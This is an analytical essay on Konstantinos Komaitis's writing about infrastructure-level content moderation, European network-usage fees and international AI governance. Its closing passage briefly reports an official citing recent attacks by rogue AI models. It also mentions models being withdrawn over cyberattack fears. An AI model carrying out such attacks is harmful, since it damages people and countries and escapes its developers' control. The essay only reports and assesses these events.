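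The first followed the attack on the US Capitol, after which Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives and extremists. In *The Slope Gets More Slippery* (Komaitis, 2021), he accepted that the decision made business sense and that Amazon's terms allowed it, but he worried about the precedent. Regulators who saw a host remove a problem so quickly might expect infrastructure providers to police content generally, by blocking addresses or inspecting packets in transit. Such methods also affect lawful material and can interfere with the domain-name system. Amazon had dropped a customer without using any of these methods, so his argument rests on a prediction about what regulators would do.

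By October he had accepted that the change was under way. In *Infrastructure And Content Moderation* (Komaitis, 2021), he wrote that if platforms fail to do their job, the infrastructure companies below them will have to do it. He argued that neutrality towards content should remain the default and that exceptions should follow "frameworks, tools and principles". By frameworks he meant clear laws, such as Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The tools included his regulatory impact assessment. For principles he looked to the Santa Clara principles, a set of transparency standards for content moderation, and to the internet's own properties.

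He did not say which cases would qualify as exceptions. His legal model, Section 230, is also a doubtful fit because it gives more certainty to the company than to the customer it removes. A host that is immune from liability whether it keeps or drops a site has little legal reason to explain its decision.

The KiwiFarms case led Komaitis to be more specific about moderation by infrastructure companies. KiwiFarms was a troll site that targeted women and minorities, especially LGBTQ people. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, first said it should not have the power to cut off such sites, but later dropped KiwiFarms. In *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?* (Komaitis, 2022), he wrote that moderation by infrastructure companies still made him uncomfortable because most people can't see it happening. But he argued that people's lives had been in danger, and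 that in such cases "inaction feels like aiding and abetting".

He proposed an "Infrastructure Appeals Panel", modelled on the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's content decisions. Infrastructure providers would pay for the panel and write its rules together with users, and it would review the providers' decisions about content worldwide. As a precedent, he cited the *lex mercatoria*, the rules medieval merchants used to settle disputes outside local law.

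Komaitis raised most of the objections himself. Speech rules are hard to write, and these would also have to account for effects on the network. Choosing the panel's members and keeping them independent would be difficult. A panel without authority could also create "false accountability" and distract legislators from the underlying problem. He did not want anyone to treat the panel as a complete answer.

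Komaitis had criticised the UDRP because trademark owners choose the bodies that judge their cases, and so bring them business. His own panel would raise a similar problem, since the companies it reviewed would fund it, but he did not address this objection. The comparison with merchant courts is not reassuring either, because both sides in those courts were merchants, while the people KiwiFarms harassed were not Cloudflare customers. He did not say whether people like them could appeal when a company refused to act. If they could not, the panel would mainly serve sites that had already lost their service.

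### Who should pay for traffic

Networks on the internet usually exchange traffic through peering or transit. In peering, they connect directly, often without payment. In transit, one pays another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. European telecom companies have campaigned since at least 2012 for a third arrangement, sending-party-network-pays, in which the network or service that sends traffic pays the network that delivers it. Telephone companies used a similar system. Because only a customer's own operator can connect calls to that customer, the operator has a termination monopoly and can charge every other operator for access.

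The chief executives of Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, Vodafone and Orange revived the demand in a letter of February 2022, calling their situation "not sustainable". They argue that a few American platforms send huge volumes of traffic without paying for the networks that carry it, while competition limits what operators can charge subscribers. Meyer (2023) reported in *Netflix, Meta and other U.S. internet companies could be forced to pay* that Europe needed up to €400 billion of extra investment to meet its 2030 connectivity target. Alessandro Gropelli of ETNO, the operators' association, told Meyer that the platforms had no real incentive to manage their traffic and that at the current pace 45 million people would miss out on high-speed access. He denied that operators would slow down anyone who refused to pay.

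Komaitis first answered in *Big Tech Pay-Outs To European ISPs Would Just Concentrate Their Power* (Komaitis, 2022) that Google and Facebook could afford the fees but their smaller competitors could not, and that the payments would give telecom companies a financial interest in the platforms' continued dominance. He has since stressed that subscribers request the traffic, over connections they have already paid for. That does not fully answer Gropelli, because neither a flat-rate subscriber nor Netflix pays more for a film in higher resolution. But viewers dislike waiting, which gives platforms another reason to use networks efficiently. Meyer reports that Netflix's co-chief executive, Greg Peters, told a telecom industry conference in Barcelona that the company had invested over $1 billion in a content delivery network, which keeps copies of films close to viewers.

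In *The Global Trend That Could Kill The Internet* (Komaitis and Park, 2022), he and K.S. Park, a law professor at Korea University, used South Korea as evidence. Under a 2016 rule there, internet providers must charge one another by volume of traffic, so a provider that hosts popular content owes money to its rivals and passes the cost on. They reported that access fees in Korea were 8 to 10 times those in Europe and 5 to 6 times those in the United States. Some content providers left or lowered the quality of their services, and start-ups faced higher barriers.

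The figures do not show how much of the gap the 2016 rule caused. Working that out would require prices from before the rule and an adjustment for the strength of Korea's three main operators. The rule also applied between internet providers, whereas the European proposal would charge the platforms directly. Better evidence of the rule's effect comes from experts who told Meyer that foreign services stopped hosting content inside Korea to avoid the fees.

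### The Lisbon Council papers

Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market and a former head of France Télécom, opened a consultation on the idea in February 2023. Komaitis had already organised a letter against it from dozens of internet experts. He and Paul Hofheinz, president of the Lisbon Council, wrote the council's *Thierry Breton’s Retro Vision* (2023). They cited BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, which had found "no evidence" that the market justified such payments. They also argued that fees would threaten net neutrality, the rule that access providers must treat all traffic equally, because operators could put pressure on a company that refused to pay only by slowing or blocking its traffic.

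Komaitis and Lohninger (2023) argued in *Why is the European Commission So Determined to Ruin the Open Internet?* that the consultation itself was unfair to ordinary users. Only telecom and content companies could answer most of its technical questions. By then the opponents included 54 members of the European Parliament and seven governments.

Meta, Amazon and Google partly fund the Lisbon Council, and all three stood to gain from defeating the fees. Komaitis told Meyer that this had not influenced his longstanding views. The dates partly support him, since he was attacking the proposal in March 2022, before his Lisbon Council papers. However, the second paper, *It's Time to Move On* (October 2024), draws on a report that Amazon Web Services commissioned. Komaitis disclosed the commission, and the paper calls the consultancy that wrote the report non-partisan.

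That paper also describes a dispute that is awkward for Komaitis's position. Deutsche Telekom had demanded large fees from Meta for a direct connection. Meta refused and had to reach Deutsche Telekom's customers through a third party, and customers then complained online about poor service. Komaitis used the episode to show what network fees would look like. It undercuts Gropelli's assurance, because an operator can make a service worse without singling out its traffic for throttling. But it happened in an unregulated market that Komaitis had told Meyer was "working perfectly". If an operator can already use its hold over its customers in this way, there is a case for regulation to protect content companies from operators, an argument he did not discuss.

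### The Digital Networks Act

The European Commission did not adopt Breton's idea. In a 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, and its January 2026 proposal for a Digital Networks Act kept that promise, as Ahram Online's *EU won't ask Big Tech to pay for telecoms overhaul* reported. Under the proposal, regulators would offer voluntary, non-binding conciliation when networks and content companies disagreed. Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026) notes that this would extend to content delivery networks. The telecom companies' association wanted binding arbitration and saw the proposal as a "continuation of the status quo", according to Mann's *Europe's telcos* (2026).

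The Internet Society, Komaitis's former employer, published a post that was suspicious for the opposite reason. The proposal requires a review after three years, and Gahnberg (2026) warned in *"Fair Share" and the Digital Networks Act (DNA)*, on the society's blog, that operators could file repeated requests for conciliation and then present the refusals as proof that cooperation had failed.

The European Parliament may act before the review. A draft report by its lead negotiator, Michał Kobosko, would make dispute resolution mandatory and create a category of "significant traffic providers" for companies that originate or deliver at least 2% of the EU's peak-hour internet traffic to users. This account comes from *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (Loi, 2026), written for a technology industry lobby that opposes the plan.

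Komaitis responded in November with *Europe Needs to Move On From Network Fees* (Komaitis, 2026). Operators now point to AI as a source of rising traffic, which he calls the latest justification for an old demand. He cites a 2021 survey of more than 15 million interconnection agreements, in which 99.9996% had the same terms for both sides. Only about 60 did not, but the survey covered the number of agreements rather than the traffic they carried, and the dispute is over a few very large senders. He also fears that European broadcasters and start-ups would end up paying. Few of them could reach the 2% threshold, so the risk to them is mostly indirect, through the content delivery networks and hosts they rely on.

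Nothing is final yet. The member states' first partial compromise text keeps the principle of equal treatment of traffic, and Kobosko's report was nearing the committee amendment stage at the end of October.

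## Think tanks and AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Komaitis began writing about artificial intelligence while he was still campaigning against network fees. He treats it mainly as a problem of international politics, asking which governments, companies and campaigners get to make the rules. In 2023 he thought AI policymakers should learn from the internet, but by 2026 he was much less sure that governments wanted to do so.

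### From the Lisbon Council to the Atlantic Council

His byline in November 2023 listed him as a non-resident fellow and senior researcher at the Lisbon Council and a non-resident fellow at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Non-resident fellows usually have their main job elsewhere. According to his DFRLab biography, he worked on data governance for The New York Times before joining the Atlantic Council. The biography gives no dates, but his 2023 byline does not mention the newspaper, so he probably worked there after the article was published and before he took his resident post at the Atlantic Council.

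He was a resident senior fellow by December 2024, when EU Cyber Direct, an EU project on cyber diplomacy, published the same biography. His author page at Tech Policy Press listed the post as current in August 2026, and the EU Cyber Direct page was unchanged that November. He leads the Atlantic Council's work on global digital governance and democracy from Geneva. He is also on the board of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups concerned with free expression and privacy, and belongs to the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments.

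### Lessons from the internet

Komaitis set out his approach in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023), an article for Tech Policy Press. He began by surveying existing efforts to govern AI. Companies had made voluntary commitments, which he called a patchwork. The EU and China were drafting AI laws, Australia and India seemed content with the laws they had, and President Biden had issued an executive order. The UN had a new advisory panel, and its agencies the ITU and UNESCO ran their own AI projects. The G7, the G20 and the OECD had all endorsed principles. The Council of Europe was negotiating a convention, and Britain was about to host a summit. He feared that these efforts, run in isolation, would overlap or conflict.

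One of the three lessons Komaitis drew from internet governance was that everybody with a stake in AI should work on the rules together, because no government or company knows enough to write them alone. He credited this method with solving complex problems on the internet "at least most of the time", but gave no example. He could have cited his own ICANN trademark team of 2009, whose rival groups agreed on the URS within six weeks, though ICANN's staff then changed parts of it.

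Another lesson was to include the Global South from the beginning. He based this on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two phases in 2003 and 2005. Governments there linked communications technology to development goals, which gave poorer countries a way to take part. But the internet grew too fast for many of them to keep up, and he did not want AI to repeat the resulting digital divide.

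Komaitis also wanted civil society to have a role in AI governance. Campaigners had fought for their place in internet governance, and he credited them with reminding states of human rights and companies of users' freedoms. He thought AI needed the same pressure because people could use it for anything from warfare to fake news.

Komaitis's article dealt with who takes part in AI governance. It did not say what the participants should decide or what would happen if they disagreed. ICANN has votes and binding contracts to settle such questions, but the article proposed nothing comparable for AI.

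### Whether AI is like the internet

Three people with long experience of ICANN have since questioned how much can be learned from its history. None of them mentioned Komaitis or was responding to him, but their arguments are relevant to his.

Milton Mueller made the most damaging objection in a keynote in The Hague, which the Internet Governance Project (2024) published. He finds calls for global governance of AI laughable because nobody has any leverage. The internet has a single root zone, the top-level directory of domain names, and anyone who abandons it loses contact with everyone still using it. Mueller calls this a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing course alone. A kettle maker has to accept ICANN's rules if it wants its domain name to work everywhere, but it can choose among AI models from several countries for its website's chatbot, and they will work without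 any worldwide agreement.

Mueller also thinks "multistakeholder" is an empty label. ICANN's founders spoke of privatization and never used the word. In his account, Internet institutions adopted it from the UN during the WSIS years because it disguised how much power they were taking from states. Any organiser can now claim to be multistakeholder by inviting enough people. Mueller wants to know who decides, and he would rather openly defend self-governance by people and organizations outside government.

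Charles Mok (2026), a Stanford researcher and Internet Society trustee, adds in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN was lucky in its timing, because the US government wanted to hand over the work and engineers were ready to take it on. Domain names also bring in regular fees, which pay for meetings and help newcomers take part. Mok doubts that anybody wants "one world, one AI". Governments that would regard a separate national internet as a threat often welcome a national AI model that works in their own language. Big companies and governments have dominated AI policy from the start, whereas civil society had a place in ICANN from its early days.

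Sophia Bekele disputed the flattering picture of ICANN. After her company applied to run .africa, she won an independent review in which a panel found that ICANN's board had broken its own bylaws. She says her evidence of misconduct never reached a trial. *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (Bekele, 2026) describes similar outcomes for others. One applicant won its review and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still refused its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. Her account raises doubts about whether winning a review gets anybody a remedy, though she writes as a losing applicant, and a list of disputes cannot show how often ICANN treats people badly.

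She also misread Mok, who replied that ICANN could not be a model for AI. Bekele pointed out that he had called it a "potential model" in a July 2024 LinkedIn post.

Komaitis's article withstands much of this criticism. He recommended wider participation, which does not require AI to have a root zone, and he never proposed putting ICANN in charge. Mok comes close to agreeing with him, since he too thinks AI governance lacks bottom-up decisions and shared power. Bekele demands that the Global South help write the rules, which is also one of Komaitis's lessons. But Komaitis has no answer to Mueller's point about leverage, because his article gives the United States, China and the AI companies no reason to share decisions they can already make alone.

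### The American retreat

In 2025 Komaitis turned from the design of institutions to the governments that support them. The Trump administration was dissolving the US Agency for International Development and had frozen other foreign aid. In *Leading Through Uncertainty and the Need to Reclaim Internet Freedom* (Komaitis, 2025), published that March, Komaitis noted that the United States had spent over $120 million between 2009 and 2017 on civil society groups that promoted freedom online. He argued that a group that has to stop work for 90 days loses its staff, which leaves nobody with the expertise to represent users at the next negotiation.

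Komaitis expected China and Russia to benefit. China tells developing countries that the right to development comes before other human rights. Russia once disdained civil society's involvement but now praises multistakeholder participation, while asking for a UN treaty to define it. He admitted that the West had helped both countries by leaving so many people behind, with 2.6 billion still offline in 2024. He even wrote that the multistakeholder model was "increasingly becoming a smokescreen", a complaint similar to Mueller's.

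As a remedy, he proposed a coalition of governments, companies and internet institutions from several regions, but he named no members and no source of funding. The essay's diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy. It is also uncomfortable for anyone who defends the model as independent of governments, because it shows how much civil society's part in it depended on one government.

By August, Komaitis wanted the EU to take the United States' place in internet governance. In *As the US retreats from internet governance, Europe must step up* (Komaitis, 2025), he argued that the EU regulates confidently at home but has little presence abroad. He said responsibility is scattered among Commission departments and national ministries, and member states have usually weakened a position by the time they agree on it. He called for a dedicated envoy, a clear digital mandate for the EU's diplomatic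 service and money for training in the Global South. Otherwise, he warned, Europe's privacy and AI laws could become regional exceptions. He was appealing to the same Commission whose network-fee plans he had spent years fighting. Some of his evidence was thin, such as "whispers" in Geneva that the Commission would not fill a vacant digital adviser post.

In *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (Komaitis, 2025), published in September, he tried to alarm Washington about China's wish to host the World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments agree every few years on the use of radio frequencies. He said hosting would give China visibility, influence over side meetings and new allies, and he warned of a "World Wide Wiretap" built on Chinese standards. He did not explain how hosting would lead to such a wiretap. A host does not get extra votes, and a conference on radio frequencies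 does not choose the internet's protocols. He also called the United States "barely present" at the ITU, which runs the conference, although the ITU's secretary-general at the time, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, was American.

His advice was to "flood the ITU and WRC with engineers, diplomats, and companies". In 2021 he had objected to Western governments treating standards as a strategic contest, because that would bring politics into technical work. He may have changed his mind because China persisted, but he did not say so or explain how the engineers' consensus method would survive.

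The UN's twenty-year review of WSIS went better than Komaitis had feared. He addressed a session of the review in July 2025, and DFRLab published his statement as *The multistakeholder model is the engine that powers the internet*. *WSIS+20 Consultation Input* (Komaitis, 2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity, praised the draft text's progress but pointed to gaps. That December, governments reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach and gave the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's discussion forum on the subject, a permanent mandate, as Rosas (2025) reported in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. The United States has since withdrawn from 66 international organizations, including the two UN bodies that review progress on WSIS and administer the forum, according to Tech Policy Press. The model therefore has a mandate but an uncertain budget, much the weakness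 Komaitis had described in March.

### The G20 and the "rule-taker" warning

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in Johannesburg in November 2025 without an American delegation. Its leaders' declaration called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI, with help for countries that lacked digital infrastructure. In *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* (Komaitis, 2025), Komaitis welcomed the declaration as a triumph for the Global South. He argued that rules and principles shape markets as much as chips do and are hard for a latecomer to change. He wrote that the United States risked becoming "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker" if others agreed on a vision for AI while it stayed away. He acknowledged that G20 declarations are non-binding and that hosting the group in 2026 would give Washington a chance to re-engage.

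On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted the US-proposed Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Their *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) favours investment in research, faster routes to market and the use of existing sector-specific rules where appropriate. It says new regulation should concentrate on problems that existing frameworks cannot address. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that every member had endorsed the principles, including China and Russia. The newspaper also reported that the principles call for no new AI regulators to be created, but the ministers' statement contains no such request.

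So far, events have gone against Komaitis's expectations. The United States missed one summit, but within ten months the G20 had backed a US text. The Johannesburg principles were also not very hard to change. The ministers kept some of their vocabulary, calling for "human-centric" and trustworthy AI and allowing for different levels of development. But Komaitis had hoped the United States would combine earlier AI principles with the Johannesburg framework, and the ministers mention the G20's previous AI work without naming Johannesburg.

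The accord is not much of an American victory either, because it binds nobody and the ministers call on each country to develop its own policies. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) attributes China's signature to tactics and notes that the Europeans still have reservations. Perhaps the two texts mostly show that the G20's language depends on which country chairs it. Binding law would be a better test of the warning, because American companies selling AI in Europe must follow the EU's AI Act whatever the G20 declares.

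The G20 leaders have not yet adopted the principles. Their summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at the Trump National Doral resort, according to Ceballos (2026) in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*. Menéndez reports in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* that South Africa, a founding member, will not attend. The September statement was made on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so reports that all members agreed may not include South Africa.

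### Age limits on social media

In December 2025 Komaitis also wrote about who may use the internet. Australia had just barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, with fines of nearly A$50 million for companies that do not take reasonable steps to keep them out. The European Parliament had voted for a non-binding resolution calling for a default minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI assistants, with access from 13 to 15 if parents consent.

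In his Techdirt article, Komaitis presents the case for such limits fairly. Some young people suffer anxiety, lost sleep, bullying or trouble concentrating, and European lawmakers cite studies in which one in four minors shows "problematic" smartphone use. Platforms make money by holding attention. Supporters argue that a 13-year-old should not be left alone with an app built to exploit the same weaknesses a casino does.

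He replies that the harm depends on the child, the platform and how they use it, so a ban helps some children at the expense of others. A gay teenager in a small town may have no other place to find people like them. He sketches three possible futures:

- **Hard gates.** More countries set minimum ages, and platforms check identity documents or faces.
- **Hybrid redesign.** Young people stay, but platforms turn off features such as endless scrolling for them, limit data collection and restrict targeted advertising.
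- **A parallel internet.** Banned teenagers move to obscure services that regulators cannot reach.

He prefers the redesign. But a platform that treats minors differently has to know which users are minors, so the redesign could need many of the age checks he dislikes in the hard-gate version. Applying the safer settings to everyone would avoid this, though he does not suggest it. A ban might also do some good even if many teenagers evade it, because a child has less reason to join a platform that most classmates have left.

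### The UN dialogue, and the risks he leaves out

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A week earlier, *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026) warned delegates against avoiding the subject of security, discussing only security, and treating developing countries as territory for the United States and China to compete over. Komaitis hoped countries' AI rules would be compatible enough for trade and research to continue, though he did not expect countries to adopt the same laws.

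Afterwards, in *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026), he came close to conceding the critics' main point. He argues that people who disagreed bitterly about censorship and privacy could still build the internet together because they all wanted their networks to connect. AI has no such shared aim, since governments cannot agree whether it is for economic growth, scientific discovery or strategic dominance. The United States and China attended without showing much interest in common commitments.

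This is a better account of the problem than the one in his 2023 article, but it still leaves out the incentive that Mueller identified. Each network became more useful by joining the others, so networks did not need to share an ideal to connect. A government that agreed with everyone in Geneva about the purpose of AI could still gain by ignoring the rules. The week before, Komaitis had suggested compatible national rules, which might have been a more modest aim, but he did not return to the idea.

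He is more precise about participation than before. Governments at the Dialogue consulted companies, open-source developers and campaigners but did not share decisions with them, and he thinks these groups should govern jointly with governments. This partly answers Mueller's question about who decides, but does not explain how they would settle a disagreement. He also says that developing countries' concerns about computing power and skills received little attention in the discussion. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China.

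To support his argument, Komaitis quotes the managing director of the Global Network Initiative on its project for a shared vision of AI governance. The article does not mention that he sits on the initiative's board. The initiative held a session on the project in Geneva right after the Dialogue, according to its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

None of these articles deals with technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and they mention catastrophic risk only in passing. In 2023 he wrote that AI was "at the brink of breaking loose" but did not explain what he meant. In June 2026 he included the security of frontier models, the most capable ones, among the subjects delegates should not avoid. His example was a US export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models over fears about cyberattacks.

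In July he wrote that the immediate challenge for much of the world was economic exclusion, rather than "theoretical existential risks". He may well be right about what many governments want to discuss, but his claim is also a judgement about risk, which needs an argument he doesn't give. Two months later, at the G20 meeting, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen cited a recent spate of attacks by rogue AI models as a reason for governments to coordinate. Such attacks are far less serious than human extinction, but they are no longer theoretical, and they can harm countries that have no AI industry.
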